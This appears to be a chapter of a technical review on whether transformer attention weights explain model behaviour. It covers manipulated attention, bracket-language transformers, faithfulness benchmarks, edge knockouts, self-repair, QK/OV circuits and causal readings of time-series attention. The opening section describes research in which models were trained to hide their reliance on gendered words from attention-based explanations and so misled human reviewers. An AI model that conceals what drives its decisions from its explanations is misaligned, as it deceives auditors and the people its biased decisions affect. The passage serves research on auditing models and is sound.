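A company might also have a practical motive to manipulate attention weights, for example to present them as evidence that its hiring model ignores gender. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models to put little attention on words they were not supposed to use, while still relying on those words for their predictions.

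They chose a set of words, such as "he" and "she", and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words).

The penalty, scaled by a factor λ, is zero when these words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 1. One task was to tell physicians from surgeons using short biographies, in data where gender helped predict the occupation. The penalty greatly reduced attention to the gendered words with little loss of accuracy. But tests without those words showed that the models still depended on them.

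The models could do this in more than one way. A recurrent network can move the information from "she" to a neighbouring word. A model without recurrence can give "she" a vector so large that even a tiny weight passes on enough information, which is the reverse of an attention sink. Measuring the norms of the weighted vectors would detect the second method but not the first, because in the first the edge from "she" carries little information.

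Pruthi and colleagues also showed people the manipulated weights of a gender-biased model, and the weights misled them into thinking the model did not rely on gender. Low attention to a word is therefore no evidence of fairness when the developer had a reason to make it low. The result does not mean that attention weights conceal what most models use, because ordinary training does not reward concealment.

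### Transformers that solve bracket languages

These recurrent classifiers all had one attention layer. In a transformer, later layers can make up for an unusual pattern in an earlier one, so training has even more ways to reach the same answer. Wen, Li and colleagues studied this in a task simple enough to analyse mathematically (*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, 2023).

The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of strings of correctly nested brackets, here with several bracket types and a limit on nesting depth. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its matching closing bracket appears. A reader might therefore expect a trained transformer to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, and might take that pattern as proof that the model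 had learned to use a stack.

Wen and colleagues proved that the task does not require any such pattern, and that a model can solve it even when the attention weights of a single layer are nearly random. A simple construction shows how equal weights could work, assuming an earlier layer has computed each bracket's depth. The next layer gives "[" a value of +1 in a slot for square brackets at depth two, and "]" a value of −1 in the same slot. With equal weights on all three brackets, these two values cancel, leaving only +1/3 from "(" in its own slot. The MLP can then predict ")".

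In this construction, the attention graph has the same weights for every string of a given length, so it does not indicate which brackets match. That information is in the values and the way they cancel. Deleting the edge from "]" would spoil the cancellation, even though nothing in the graph marks that edge as special.

Wen and colleagues also trained small transformers in the standard way, to test whether training finds the odd solutions that had been proved possible. The models reached very different solutions, and their attention patterns often looked nothing like a stack. A transformer can therefore solve a task perfectly without showing a recognisable algorithm in its attention graph, and inspecting one head or one weight matrix in isolation can mislead. Analysing all the parts together may still explain the model, and the result comes from a language of brackets, which is much simpler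 than English.

### Graph transformers that learn another graph

Nobody knows the right graph for ordinary text. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies data that come with a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The task is to classify each node, for example a paper by its research topic.

They compared several designs. In the dense design, every node can attend to every other, as in a transformer without a mask. In the biased design, a version of Graphormer, the model adds 1/d to each attention score, where d is the distance between the two nodes in the given graph. To get one attention graph per model, they used rollout without the residual path. They then kept the heaviest edges, about as many as the given graph has, and used F1 to measure their overlap with the given graph.

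The table shows the results for models with one layer and one head. The last column is the average overlap for the same number of random edges, calculated from the sizes of the graphs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, biased | Accuracy, dense | Overlap, biased | Overlap, dense | Overlap, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 85% | 69% | 46.8% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 75% | 69% | 28.2% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
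| Chameleon (Wikipedia) | 57% | 49% | 51.0% | 0.76% | 0.70% |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia) | 40% | 35% | 84.1% | 0.07% | 0.80% |
| Cornell (web pages) | 65% | 69% | 57.4% | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Texas (web pages) | 77% | 75% | 58.4% | 0.61% | 0.97% |
| Wisconsin (web pages) | 80% | 81% | 58.1% | 1.48% | 0.82% |

The dense models' graphs overlap with the given graphs about as little as random edges do. The overlap never exceeded 3.7%, even with two layers or two heads. The dense models receive only each node's features, such as the words in a paper, and not the citations, which makes the low overlap less surprising. It means that the models learned to classify papers without reconstructing who cited whom.

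El and colleagues also conclude that different designs can perform alike while moving information along different routes. Their results support this only for the three networks of university web pages, where accuracies differ by no more than about four points. These networks have only 183 to 251 pages each, and accuracy varied by 3 to 10 points between runs. Their links mostly join pages of different categories, so following them doesn't help much. On the other four datasets, the dense models were 5 to 16 points less accurate.

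Equal accuracy would not prove that two models give the same answers, since they could be right about different texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models are stronger evidence on this point because they were trained to match the original model's prediction for each text.

In the dense models, a few nodes received heavy attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the models classify a node by comparing it with these "reference nodes". The hypothesis is reasonable, but attention sinks would produce the same pattern. Telling the two apart would require at least measuring the norms of the value vectors, and preferably also testing how the predictions respond when the reference nodes change.

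### Scoring attention against other methods

Since a graph may be one of many that would work, a more modest use of attention is to rank the input words and test the ranking. Benchmarks measure comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's output changes when we remove the highest-ranked words, and sufficiency, which is how little it changes when we keep only those words. A ranking could do well on one and badly on the other. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", either word alone may be sufficient for a negative prediction, so removing just one of them may have no effect.

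Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared rankings for BERT classifiers. BERT classifies a text from the vector of a special classification token. One method ranked words by that token's attention to them, averaged over all heads and layers. A second first multiplied each weight by its gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the weight did, and ignored negative gradients. SHAP, an established method, runs the model many times with different words masked. The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better:

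| Ranking | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention clearly beats chance here, but adding gradients improves it by well over half on all three datasets. The combined method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model, so it takes much less compute than SHAP. The gain is consistent with the substitution tests, since an attention weight measures how much of a value the head used, and the gradient estimates whether using more or less of it would have mattered.

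For language models that generate text, the results are less favourable. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested nine methods, including random scores, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They first had to correct the test, because an earlier version kept each word with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gave high scores to everything kept more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and attention about 17. Although random scores contain no information about the text, they then got a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.052 for attention.

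Huang and Chan fixed this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.25 and 0.09 have a mean of 0.17, and taking their square roots raises the mean to 0.4 without changing their order. They repeated the comparison for shares from 5% to 95% and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve.

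The attention method used the raw weights of the last layer. Averaged over five datasets, its sufficiency was 0.493 for one model and 0.461 for the other, close to the best methods (0.505 and 0.467) and above random scores (0.427 and 0.365). But its comprehensiveness was 0.768 and 0.507, about the same as random scores (0.779 and 0.499). Keeping only the words with the most attention preserved the output better than keeping random words, but removing them changed the output about as much as removing random words, possibly because the rest of the text contained the same information.

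The best comprehensiveness scores, 0.919 and 0.520, came from Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with the values and with query-key scores. Its lead over the next-best method was only 0.003 on one of the models. Most methods, including theirs, beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the text. The test also replaces removed words with vectors of zeros, which the models would not normally receive as input, so part of the measured effect may come from the unusual input rather than the missing words.

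The weak result for attention may also be due to using the last layer, where each position's vector already mixes many tokens and attention sinks may take much of the weight. Eggen and colleagues averaged over all layers and used a token dedicated to classification. The two studies also differ in models, tasks and measures, so they do not show that attention is inherently a better guide in BERT than in Llama.

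Eggen and colleagues are sceptical of tests that change attention weights directly. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they argue that a model learns these weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights alone produces a state that no training would reach. This is a good reason not to treat the altered model as a realistic alternative, but it is a weaker objection when the aim is to find out what the existing model depends on, since that requires changing something and observing the effect. For example, in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised language models' attention to function words by 16–24%, with mostly null or mixed effects on predictions.

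Benchmarks that mask words cannot show whether a particular edge explains the model's answer. In Huang and Chan's main test, the model computes new attention weights for each masked text, so it no longer uses the graph being evaluated. A method can correctly identify an important word and still be wrong about the path by which that word affected the answer.

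## Intervening on edges and explaining why they form

To test a path, we have to change edges inside the running model while keeping the text the same. Several methods do this, and two common ones can lead to opposite conclusions about the same edge.

### Four ways to change an edge

The table shows four interventions on the edge from step 1 to step 3 in the running example:

| Intervention | Weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 | Output at step 3 |
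|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 1.851 |
| Block the edge before the softmax | 0, 0.018, 0.982 | 1.964 |
| Set the value it carries to zero | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 1.734 |
| Use a value of 3 from another input | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 2.086 |
| Add 2 to the score | 0.495, 0.009, 0.495 | 1.486 |

Blocking sets the score to minus infinity, as a causal mask does, and the softmax then divides the edge's weight among the other positions. Zeroing does not change the weights. Using a value from another input is a form of activation patching, and its advantage is that the model does produce such values. Adding a bias λ to a score multiplies its exponential by e^λ, which is about 7.4 when λ = 2. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) uses a bias to direct a driving model's attention to a chosen road user.

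Blocking this edge raises the output, while zeroing its value lowers it. If the edge has weight a and value v, and the other values have a weighted mean of μ, the output changes by

a(μ − v) for blocking, and −av for zeroing.

Blocking therefore measures how the value v differs from μ, which replaces it. It has no effect when v equals μ, however large the edge's contribution. Zeroing the edge to an attention sink whose value is zero has no effect, but blocking it enlarges the contributions of all the other tokens. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) makes the same point about deleting groups of tokens, where rescaling the remaining weights can shrink or enlarge the error.

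The effect on one head may also poorly predict the effect on the whole model. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared blocking and zeroing for the opening token in a model that controls a robot. Blocking changed the robot's final action less than zeroing did from all 15 starting states, even though it changed the attention layers' own outputs more on average. The difference in the final action must therefore have arisen later in the computation, rather than from redistributed attention replacing what the opening token supplied.

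### Knockout and factual recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) made the best-known use of blocking in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, and "is owned by" expresses the relation. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 sentences per model that it completed correctly.

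The last position has to produce the answer, so Geva and colleagues blocked the edges to it from the subject. They blocked these edges in every head, for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, then repeated the experiment with the edges from the other words.

Blocking the subject's edges in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the edges from the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This difference in layers suggests that the last position receives information about the relation first and then about the subject.

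Other experiments in the paper indicate what the subject's edges carry. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last subject token into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", none of which were in the prompt. Switching off parts of the model showed that this information came mainly from the early MLPs. An edge from "Man" can therefore carry facts about the character that are not in the word itself or visible in the attention matrix.

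Blocking many edges at once measures their combined effect. If blocking edges across nine layers of heads has a large effect, some of those edges must matter, but any single one may be dispensable. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of robot-control models, suggests comparing the effects of blocking different numbers of layers. If blocking all layers does great damage but blocking any narrow window of layers does little, the information probably travels by many routes.

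The layers also vary between models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout with English and non-English prompts and found the largest drops in layers 10 to 20 for both. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) switched off whole attention and MLP outputs instead of edges. In models based on Qwen, recall depended mostly on the early attention layers, so Geva and colleagues' account of the early MLPs may not hold there.

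A knockout also needs a control, since blocking almost any edge disturbs the model a little. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests whether particular heads link a cultural item to its associated identity. It blocks the edges from the item to that identity and then, as a control, the edges from the same item to an unrelated identity. Only the first knockout should weaken the association.

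### When other parts compensate

A knockout with little effect is harder to interpret because later parts of a model can make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that was also completing facts. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts, a later attention layer in their examples contributed more to the original answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the answer's score, lowered it less.

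McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's score without passing through later layers, from its total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because removing an important layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output, making the total effect at least as large.

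Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. In practice, the amount recovered varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

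Some of this repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges all the other contributions. For one head of a small model, this happened on 91% of the tokens tested when Rushing and Nanda replaced its output with one from other text, and on every token when they replaced it with zeros. This is another reason to prefer patching to zeroing.

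Removing an edge while holding later components fixed, so that they cannot compensate, estimates how much the edge contributed in the original run. Letting later components respond to the removal shows whether the edge is necessary, which it can easily fail to be even if it contributed in the original run.

### Biasing attention toward function words

Dangal and Shakya increased attention to function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation) instead of blocking it, to test the idea that these words act as relays, gathering information from nearby text and passing it along. If so, more attention to them should help a model use its context. Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds the same bias to the score of every function word, in all heads and layers. They tried biases of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

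At a bias of 2, they report that attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16–24%. The effects on performance, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10 | No significant improvement (at best 0.33 points) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse at every bias, by up to 5.03 points |
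| OPT-1.3B | 5 | On average 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is largely descriptive, and that function words contribute through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive. As further evidence, they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. But the random words also went in at random places, so the location may explain part of the difference. A new comma gives the model an extra position at which to compute, whereas the bias only redirects attention to existing positions.

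The null results count against the simple view that more attention to a useful kind of word must improve predictions. They are weaker evidence about particular edges. All the models are small, and applying one bias to every head could help some heads while disrupting others. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they looked for effects at distances up to 90 tokens. They treat the harm to LLaMA-3B as a preliminary finding because it rests on two seeds. Oddly, the largest harm also came from the smallest bias, which multiplies each exponential by only 1.1.

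The shift is also surprisingly small. A bias of 2 multiplies the exponentials by 7.4, so a rise of only 16–24% in a function word's weight within one row requires function words to already hold about 80% of the weight. That is unlikely in models with attention sinks. OPT's starting value of 0.0113 also equals its average over all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included every token. If so, the real boost to function words was larger than reported.

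A more basic problem is that Dangal and Shakya do not define the outcome measure in their description of this experiment. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", which elsewhere in the paper can mean either a fall in attention with distance or a fall in prediction quality. If it means a fall in attention here, the experiment did not measure the models' behaviour.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that the rate at which attention falls does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. Their main evidence is that OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials at 80 tokens, while LLaMA-1B did so in 58.5%. But attention had fallen less in OPT (82%) than in LLaMA-1B (90%), so the model that kept more attention also retrieved better. This agrees with the prediction they say it contradicts, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

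### Two circuits behind each edge

Even a well-controlled knockout leaves open why the edge formed and what the model did with the value. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, answer these questions with two different matrices. If x_i and x_j are the vectors at two positions, then

score of j for i = x_i (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_jᵀ / √d,

contribution of j to i = A_ij x_j (W_V W_O),

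where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the query, key and value projections and W_O is the head's part of the output projection. The first product in brackets is the core of the query-key (QK) circuit, which sets where a head attends. The second is the core of the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what effect a position has once the head attends to it. The attention matrix contains only the result of the QK circuit for one input, and nothing from the OV circuit.

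In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, both circuits can be written out as tables over pairs of tokens. Elhage and colleagues found many heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token raises the probability of that token coming next. The tables are complete, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries.

Separating the circuits also explains some of a model's mistakes. Suppose a head helps to complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", it attends to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. But the OV circuit's output for "keep" doesn't depend on which word is attending to it, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors.

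### How an induction head works

In models with two or more layers, one head can affect where another attends. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the head raises the probability of "Sally".

This takes two layers. In the first, a head that attends to the previous token copies "Aunt" into the vector at "Sally". In the second, the induction head's query at the later "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally", which encodes that the previous token was "Aunt". The head therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit copies that word into the prediction.

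Here is a minimal invented version, for the four tokens "Aunt Sally and Aunt". A match gives a score of 5 and everything else scores 0:

| Token | Previous token stored in its vector | Score for the last "Aunt" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| Sally | Aunt | 5 | 0.980 |
| and | Sally | 0 | 0.007 |
| Aunt | and | 0 | 0.007 |

The attention graph correctly has a heavy edge from "Sally" to the last "Aunt". But a head that always attends two tokens back would produce much the same edge, and so would one that attends to any name. We can't distinguish these rules from a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token, which a preference for names could not explain.

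The first-layer edge from the first "Aunt" to "Sally" affects the answer by changing a key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. If we block this edge, no key matches any more and the second layer's weights all become 0.25. Path methods misrepresent this effect, because multiplying the two attention matrices treats the edge as if it carried content to the output. Without a residual path, the product gives the first "Aunt" a share of 99% and "Sally", the word that the model copies, less than 1%. Half-and-half rollout gives all four tokens about 25% each.

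Gradients can miss the first "Aunt" as well. The derivative of an attention weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when a is 0.98. As Elhage and colleagues point out, when a head attends very confidently, gradients therefore assign little credit to the information that made it attend there.

They worked out this mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs. They later corrected a programming error that had hidden some interactions between heads. The correction showed that two of the induction heads depended on an additional first-layer head, but the basic mechanism still held.

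### From positions to features

Newer work replaces the positions in the graph with smaller units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build attribution graphs, whose nodes are mostly features. Features are learned components of a model's vectors that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "say a word beginning with D". An edge measures how much one feature adds to another on a particular prompt. To make these effects add up exactly, they replace the MLPs with a more interpretable approximation, include its errors as extra nodes, and hold the attention weights fixed.

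Holding attention fixed removes the QK circuit from the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The attribution graph linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but did not show why the model had attended to it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but did not show how the model had picked the right option. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

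A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. If the vector at the attending position is a sum of features u_f with strengths a_f, and the vector at the other position is a sum of features w_g with strengths b_g, then the score is

Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g u_f (W_Q W_Kᵀ) w_gᵀ / √d,

plus terms for a constant and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge between features, which identifies the heads whose scores need explaining.

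For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. In an earlier step, heads at "Sally" had matched a feature for first names with one for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." So induction in the large model depended partly on meaning, not just on repeated tokens.

They then tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in the relevant heads, only in the QK calculation, leaving the values unchanged. The model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This is a more specific test than blocking the edge, because it changes the proposed reason for the edge. They had to alter 3–10% of all heads to get the full effect. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating.

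Another case tested the model on whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right for a banana, and others when it was wrong. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads weakened the edges in the first group, strengthened those in the second and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

The method explains scores better than it explains weights, which also depend on the scores of the other positions. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for those influences by hand. The number of pairs is also a problem, since 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for a single score. Other methods look for a few directions that account for most of a score. Franco and Crovella search for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language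 Models* (2025). *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also measures how much of the score its components leave unexplained.

### Training a model to use fewer edges

Another approach is to change the model so that it has fewer edges to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to every edge of an already trained model. Each gate is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open), and the query and key determine the probability that it opens. A closed gate removes its edge after the softmax without rescaling the others, so a head can output nothing. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, below a chosen limit.

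| Model | Edges kept | Original loss | Limit on the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of these limits. An increase of 0.02 to 0.04 in loss raises perplexity by about 2–4%, which is a small change. The sparse OLMo model also kept most of its performance on standard tests. For a text of 64 tokens, the length used to train the sparse GPT-2, its 144 heads would have roughly 660 edges in total, compared with about 300,000 in the original, if the percentage refers to edges that the causal mask allows.

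The remaining graphs are easier to analyse. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer in the original GPT-2, but only 9 in the sparse version. Most of those 9 had the clear pattern of an induction head. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

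Sparsity also helps with feature-level explanations. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", Draye and colleagues traced most of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small" to five heads in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so the analysis could skip them, which cut the time to compute a graph from hours to minutes.

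The drawback is that these explanations apply to the sparse model. It was trained to make predictions similar to the original's, but models can make similar predictions with different attention, as the adversarial classifiers of 2019 did. The sparse circuit is therefore only a hypothesis about why the original GPT-2 gave an answer, and it has to be tested on that model. Deploying the sparse model instead, where possible, avoids this problem, though Draye and colleagues warn against treating even its circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation. Whether a large language model trained this way from the start would develop simpler circuits is still an open question.

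## Attention over time series: edges and causes

Intervening on an edge can show that a forecast depended on an earlier time step, but it changes only the model, not the process that produced the measurements. In time series, dependence in the model is easy to mistake for causation in the world, because causes come before their effects and edges under a causal mask also run from earlier steps to later ones. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026), for example, plots attention to each lag (the number of steps back) and treats it as the changing importance of past periods. Attention to one unusual period shifts to longer lags over the next nine periods, and the paper recommends using such patterns to find large shocks. However, any step whose key scores highly with every query would produce the same pattern, whether or not it affected what came later.

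### Two offices with the same data

Suppose that the electricity used for cooling in two offices follows the same rule:

use at hour t + 1 = 0.8 × thermometer reading at hour t + noise.

Two offices record thermometer readings and electricity use. In the first, staff turn on the air conditioning when the air is hot, and the thermometer only records the temperature, while in the second, the thermometer controls the air conditioning. The measurements could be identical, so training on them could produce the same model with the same attention weights. But warming the thermometer by hand would raise electricity use only in the second office. Analyzing the weights cannot reveal which office the data came from without information from outside the data.

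Training rewards the model for using the thermometer's reading even if the thermometer only records the heat, as with the two evenings of electricity demand. Warming the thermometer by hand would then change the forecast and make it wrong.

Granger causality, a standard concept in time series analysis, concerns prediction. X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past allows, which is true of the thermometer in both offices. Going from prediction to causes takes further assumptions. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, list four:

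- Hidden influences on the target are unrelated to the measured non-causes, once the measured causes are known.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
- The model's input reaches back far enough to include every cause.
- The effects of different causes do not cancel exactly.

The office with the passive thermometer violates the first assumption if nobody records the air temperature separately. Hourly data can easily violate the second, because a lot can happen within an hour. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (2026) tested the third with true lags and model windows of 3, 5 and 10 steps. Its method ignored the unnecessary lags when the window was longer than the true lag, but did much worse when the window was shorter.

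Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that a past value is a direct cause exactly when the distribution of the next value is sensitive to it. The theorem is about gradients of that distribution, not attention weights.

### What counts as a node

The meaning of an edge also depends on what the model uses as a position:

| Node | What an edge connects |
|---|---|
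| All variables at one time step | Two times, with no indication of which variables mattered |
| A patch of consecutive steps | Two segments, with only a rough lag |
| One variable's whole history | Two variables, with no lag |
| One variable at one time step | A particular variable at a particular lag |

If each node is a time step containing ten variables, one edge could reflect any of 100 pairs of source and target variables. *VarDrop* (2025) argues that such nodes don't properly capture correlations between variables. PatchTST uses patches of consecutive time steps as nodes, which makes the lag ambiguous. With non-overlapping patches of 16 steps, an edge from one patch to the next could reflect any lag from 1 to 31 steps.

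The iTransformer makes each variable's entire input series a single node, as *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes. An edge from temperature to demand therefore doesn't show whether the model used temperatures from the last hour or the previous day. The model may not need an edge to capture how demand depends on its own past, since the demand node already contains that past. *Data Augmentation in Time Series Forecasting through Inverted Framework* (2025) warns that this design can add noise when the variables are not really correlated. The graphs of Roy and colleagues also connect variables, but at a single time step.

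Wang and colleagues give every variable at every lag its own node, which makes the edges specific but the graph large. Ten variables with 50 lags need 500 nodes. When a language model receives a series as text, as in the experiments of Bao and colleagues, the commas are nodes too.

### Why the Temporal Fusion Transformer shares its values

Averaging attention matrices across heads is usually misleading, because each head has its own values. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim et al., 2019) presents a forecasting model, the TFT, designed to avoid this problem.

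In the TFT, each head has its own queries and keys, but all H heads share one value projection. The layer then averages their outputs. With V for the shared values, the calculation, which *A novel automatic wind power prediction framework* (2023) also sets out, is

(1/H) Σ_h A_h V = [(1/H) Σ_h A_h] V.

The average matrix is therefore exactly the one the layer applies. If one head attends only to step 1 and another only to step 2, a weight of 0.5 on each step correctly describes the result.

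Sharing values doesn't make the edges causal. The recurrent network before the attention layer has already mixed information from different times into each vector, as in the classifiers of 2019. *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) incorrectly interprets the size of A_ij as the correlation between the features at two times. Correlations are symmetric and can be negative, while attention weights are usually asymmetric and never negative.

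### When training writes the causes into attention

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, give a case where attention does recover the causal graph. They fix a graph in which each position has at most one parent, an earlier position that directly affects it. For each sequence, they draw a new table of transition probabilities and use it to generate each token from its parent. They choose the last token at random, and the model has to predict what would follow it according to the table. To do this, the model must estimate the table from the sequence, which requires matching tokens to their parents.

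They prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns to do this. In the first layer, every position that has a parent ends up putting nearly all its attention weight on that parent, and the remaining weight shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the sequence length.

The proof relies on the fact that information can only be lost along a chain, so a token's parent carries more information about it than its grandparent does. Suppose each token takes one of two equally common values and copies its parent with probability 0.9. Under the paper's formula, the training gradient on the score is then proportional to 0.64 for the parent and 0.51 for the grandparent. The parent's score grows faster, and the softmax widens the gap until the parent has almost all the weight.

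In the second layer, the last token attends to every position whose parent has the same value as the last token. But the last token was chosen at random and has no parent, so none of these heavy edges represents a cause in the data. Even in the first layer, a position without a parent spreads its weight evenly over itself and all earlier positions. Someone who doesn't know the causal graph therefore can't assume that a heavy edge belongs to it.

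The theorem assumes a simplified model with no MLPs, and training that adjusts only two blocks of weights, one after the other, with effectively unlimited data. Nichani and colleagues also trained all the weights of a two-layer model and found the same pattern. In experiments where positions had two or three parents, each head learned a different parent, but they did not prove this.

The model also observes every parent. If a parent were hidden, another of its children could be the most informative remaining position, and the same gradient would strengthen an edge to that child.

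The graph over positions is the same for every sequence, so the simplified model's first-layer attention matrix does not depend on the input. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) instead varies the lag from one sequence to the next. It trains three-layer transformers on sequences with lags such as 1, 2 and 3, and compares their attention maps with those of a hand-built solution that picks the lag from context. For lags of 1 and 2, it reports a remarkable similarity, judged from plots.

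### Inferring causes from a trained model

In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) interpret A_ij in the last attention layer of an existing model as the total effect of position j on position i, including indirect effects through other positions. If the value vectors at different positions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance matrix of the outputs is proportional to AAᵀ. They use this matrix to test whether two positions are still correlated after accounting for others, and do not treat each heavy edge as a cause.

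For the three-step matrix from x = (1, 0, 2), this gives a correlation of 0.11 between steps 2 and 3, which falls to 0.02 after accounting for step 1. An algorithm would probably remove the link between steps 2 and 3 and keep step 1's links to both. The full method returns a family of causal graphs that fit these tests, with marks for possible hidden common causes.

The method assumes that a linear causal model with Gaussian noise describes the last layer's outputs, and that its independences match those of the causal graph. It also assumes that a causal model generated every training sequence, and that each position's output identifies the token at that position. Masked language models like BERT roughly meet this last condition because they learn to recover hidden tokens. A forecaster instead learns to predict the next value.

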